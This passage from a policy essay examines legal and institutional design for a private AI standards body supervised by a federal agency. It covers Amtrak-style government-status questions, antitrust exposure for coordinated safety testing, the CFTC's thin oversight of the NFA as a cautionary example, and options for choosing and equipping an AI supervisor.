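A president who disliked a safety rule could now tell the supervisor to reject it, and could dismiss any official who refused. The private board that Thomas relies on for independence would give only indirect protection, because the supervisor would still approve the body's budget and rules and could veto new directors. The president could therefore deny the body funds or block its work without dismissing any directors.

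Courts also have to regard the private board as private. In 1995, the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, as part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. In a second Amtrak case, in 2015, the Court also considered the government's control over the railroad's mission, operations and budget.

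If a court classed the AI body as governmental on such grounds, its directors might need appointment as federal officers, and the president could probably dismiss them. If the court classed it as private, the nondelegation doctrine would require a supervisor with real control. Each power that Congress gives the supervisor to satisfy that doctrine makes the body resemble Amtrak a little more. Thomas's design would probably count as private, because the supervisor could veto directors but not choose them. But the FCC appoints the board of the telephone nonprofit that won in 2025, so that decision might not cover a board that mostly chooses itself.

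Congress can still make political control harder to abuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the other party. Either rule could block updates by an AI body that needs its supervisor's approval to change a test. If the quorum were three and the president filled only two seats, the commission couldn't approve any updates. Congress could avoid this by letting senior staff approve routine changes and reserving commissioners' votes for new rules and major penalties.

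### Antitrust protection

Suppose five developers with most of the market agree to test every new model for four extra weeks. They may be trying to prevent a disaster, but good motives don't make an agreement between competitors legal. Customers get new models later, and none of the five has to fear that another will release first. If they also agree that cloud companies should refuse to host anyone who skips the tests, it looks like a boycott. *Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends fair procedures and narrow limits on the information members share, which would help.

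On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A voluntary standards body would give future plaintiffs stronger evidence of an agreement, because a signed rulebook with penalties is better evidence than public statements.

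Two older cases about the New York Stock Exchange show that government supervision can protect an industry body from antitrust law. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas broker who was not a member, and wouldn't tell him why. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law. The SEC had no power to review that kind of decision, so nobody outside the exchange had judged whether it was justified. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions, because the SEC could review the rates and had been doing so for years.

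A 2015 Supreme Court case about dentists in North Carolina shows how active a supervisor may need to be. A state board made up mostly of practicing dentists had told people without dental licenses to stop whitening teeth. The board claimed the states' immunity from antitrust law, but the Court rejected the claim because no state official had reviewed the decision. The Court said that a supervisor must review the substance of a board's decisions and be able to veto or change them, and that the possibility of supervision was not enough.

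The dental ruling sets a higher standard than the telephone case. An agency that approves every rule without reading it might satisfy the Constitution and still leave an industry body's members exposed to antitrust suits. The dental ruling concerns state boards, and Congress can write any exemption it chooses for a federal body. But if Congress exempted only rules that the supervisor had actually reviewed, developers would have a reason to want a competent supervisor.

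The NFA has an additional safeguard because the law requires the CFTC, when approving an NFA rule, to consider competition and look for the least anticompetitive way of reaching its goal. A rule that takes effect through the ten-day provision does not receive that approval, so its antitrust protection may be weaker.

Thomas's quickest route, the Defense Production Act, also depends on officials taking part. The president would first have to find that conditions exist that may directly threaten national defense. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, would have to conclude in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Companies that then acted within the agreement would have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

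An AI agreement under the Act could begin within months and would lapse after five years unless the government renewed it. The companies would rely on officials whom the president can dismiss, so a change of administration could end the agreement after the companies had come to depend on it.

### The CFTC's capacity in 2026

The CFTC should have five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. By June 2026 it had only its chairman, Michael Selig, which left him to decide every NFA disciplinary appeal that reached the agency. In *The CFTC's One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy*, Lothian (2026) calls for all five seats to be filled and warns that one-person control makes the agency easier to lobby and its decisions easier to challenge in court. A single commissioner can act quickly, but nobody else inside the commission can vote against a bad decision or publish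 a dissent.

The CFTC's staff has also shrunk, and at the end of 2025 it was 21 percent below its average for the previous ten years, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026). The agency brought nearly 80 percent fewer enforcement cases in 2025 than in an average year of the previous decade. A former CFTC lawyer told NPR that a staff shortage led it to drop a currency fraud case against a company accused of taking millions from its users. The CFTC says it is on track to hire about 100 people by the end of 2026, and its staff grew slightly during the year.

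Part of the drop in cases is deliberate. In its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026), the CFTC promises to concentrate on fraud, manipulation and theft of customers' money, and to spend less effort on technical violations. That choice is defensible, but it reduces the threat of larger CFTC fines behind the NFA's smaller penalties. The CFTC imposed the large fines on Goldman and the other swap dealers mostly for the kind of reporting and record-keeping failures it now plans to treat as less important.

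The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's duties have grown. It oversees futures with a face value of about $31 trillion and swaps with a face value of $352 trillion, and it is preparing to oversee much of the crypto market. Between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, Congress raised its annual budget only from $320 million to $365 million. The division that supervises the NFA also oversees brokers, pools, advisors and swap dealers.

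According to the same financial report, in fiscal 2025 the CFTC also stopped requiring banks that hold brokers' customer funds to give it read-only electronic access to the accounts. Brokers still report how much customer money each bank holds, and the NFA and CME still check balances with the banks every day. But the change bears directly on the lessons of Peregrine, because the CFTC gave up a way to look at the accounts without relying on the brokers or the private examiners.

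The CFTC's inspector general has not recently checked how well the agency supervises the NFA. The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the six months to March 2026, lists audits of the agency's accounts, computer security and whistleblower program, among others, but none of its oversight of the NFA. The office had a two-person audit team and five vacancies. It warned that some CFTC divisions may have lost valuable skills as people left. The agency had yet to carry out 25 of the office's earlier recommendations, 16 of them about how the agency identifies and manages risks.

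The commission appoints the inspector general, so with only one commissioner, the person who runs the agency also controls the appointment of the official who audits it. The inspector general's office reported no interference with its work. Congress can also get information from the Government Accountability Office, which planned to begin an inquiry in December 2026 into the CFTC's staff losses. That inquiry could usefully cover how many people now review the NFA's work and when they last repeated one of its examinations.

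### Who should supervise an AI body

After *Slaughter*, Thomas sees no reason to prefer one agency over another for its formal independence, so he compares them mainly on expertise and fit. The table covers the three leading options.

| | SEC | CAISI, expanded into a supervisor | A new agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience supervising private regulators | Decades, with FINRA and the exchanges | None; its parent institute does not regulate | None at first |
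| Knowledge of frontier models | Little | Already tests them | Would have to hire it |
| Clearances for cyber and biological tests | Lacks the staff and systems | Already coordinates with other agencies, some of which hold classified knowledge | Would have to build them |
| Political control | The president can probably dismiss commissioners | The commerce secretary and the president | The president can probably dismiss its leaders |
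| Main drawback | Can't judge the tests it would approve | Small, with unstable leadership | Hardest to pass and slow to set up |

Thomas also rejects several other agencies. He thinks the FTC and the FCC carry too much political baggage, the Energy Department has no regulatory culture, and the Treasury is too far from the technology. Committees of several agencies have been slow.

The SEC's experience supervising an industry body would be easier to copy than CAISI's technical expertise. Lawyers who have reviewed FINRA's rules and heard appeals could move to a new supervisor and bring the procedures with them. Engineers who can judge the quality of a biological test and have the clearances to see its results are much harder to find. Without them, the SEC would have to rely on the industry body's judgment on the most important questions.

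CAISI is still a risky choice. Thomas would split it, moving model testing and coordination with other agencies into the new supervisor and leaving standards, international work and the assessment of foreign adversaries' models where they are. The office has already had trouble keeping a director, and splitting its small staff could leave both halves understaffed. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American industry. Thomas argues that any supervisor will now follow the party in power, and that is probably true of major decisions. But a department that routinely helps companies sell their products may also be slow to notice a lenient test when no politician is paying attention.

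A supervisor with several commissioners from both parties would at least give someone the standing to object in public. The CFTC's empty seats show that Congress can't assume a president will fill such positions, so it would have to specify in the law what happens when they stay vacant.

### Knowing when to overrule

Like the CFTC, an AI supervisor would hear appeals against harsh decisions but not lenient ones. A developer that appeals will bring its own engineers, so the agency can choose between two expert accounts, which is much easier than producing one. If the industry body approves a dangerous model, nobody will bring the agency a second account, so it would have to produce one itself.

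Peregrine fits this pattern because neither customers nor the NFA gave the CFTC a reason to question the NFA's examinations. The CFTC could better judge the NFA's reviews of capital models because it had its own standard for those models. An AI supervisor would start without such a standard.

The agency doesn't need to know as much as the industry body, provided it can check some of the body's work. Suppose the body approves 40 models and major updates in a year and gets four of them wrong. If the agency picked five approvals at random and repeated the tests, it would have a 43 percent chance of including at least one of the four. With ten, the chance rises to 70 percent. The agency would need good engineers and the same access to the models that the body had, but far fewer people.

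Repeating the body's tests would not reveal that they were too easy. The supervisor also needs people with no stake in the body's reputation, such as national laboratory staff or METR's researchers, to design different tests. It should also see what the body's examiners thought before managers settled the final view. Even a government lawyer who doesn't understand the model can see that two of five examiners opposed an approval and that it deserves a closer look.

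A president could also overrule a sound decision and call it a technical correction. If the supervisor has no tests of its own, Congress and the courts cannot easily distinguish such an override from a real disagreement about the evidence. A requirement to publish reasons would help, but some of the reasons would involve classified tests, and a court would need judges and staff cleared to read them.
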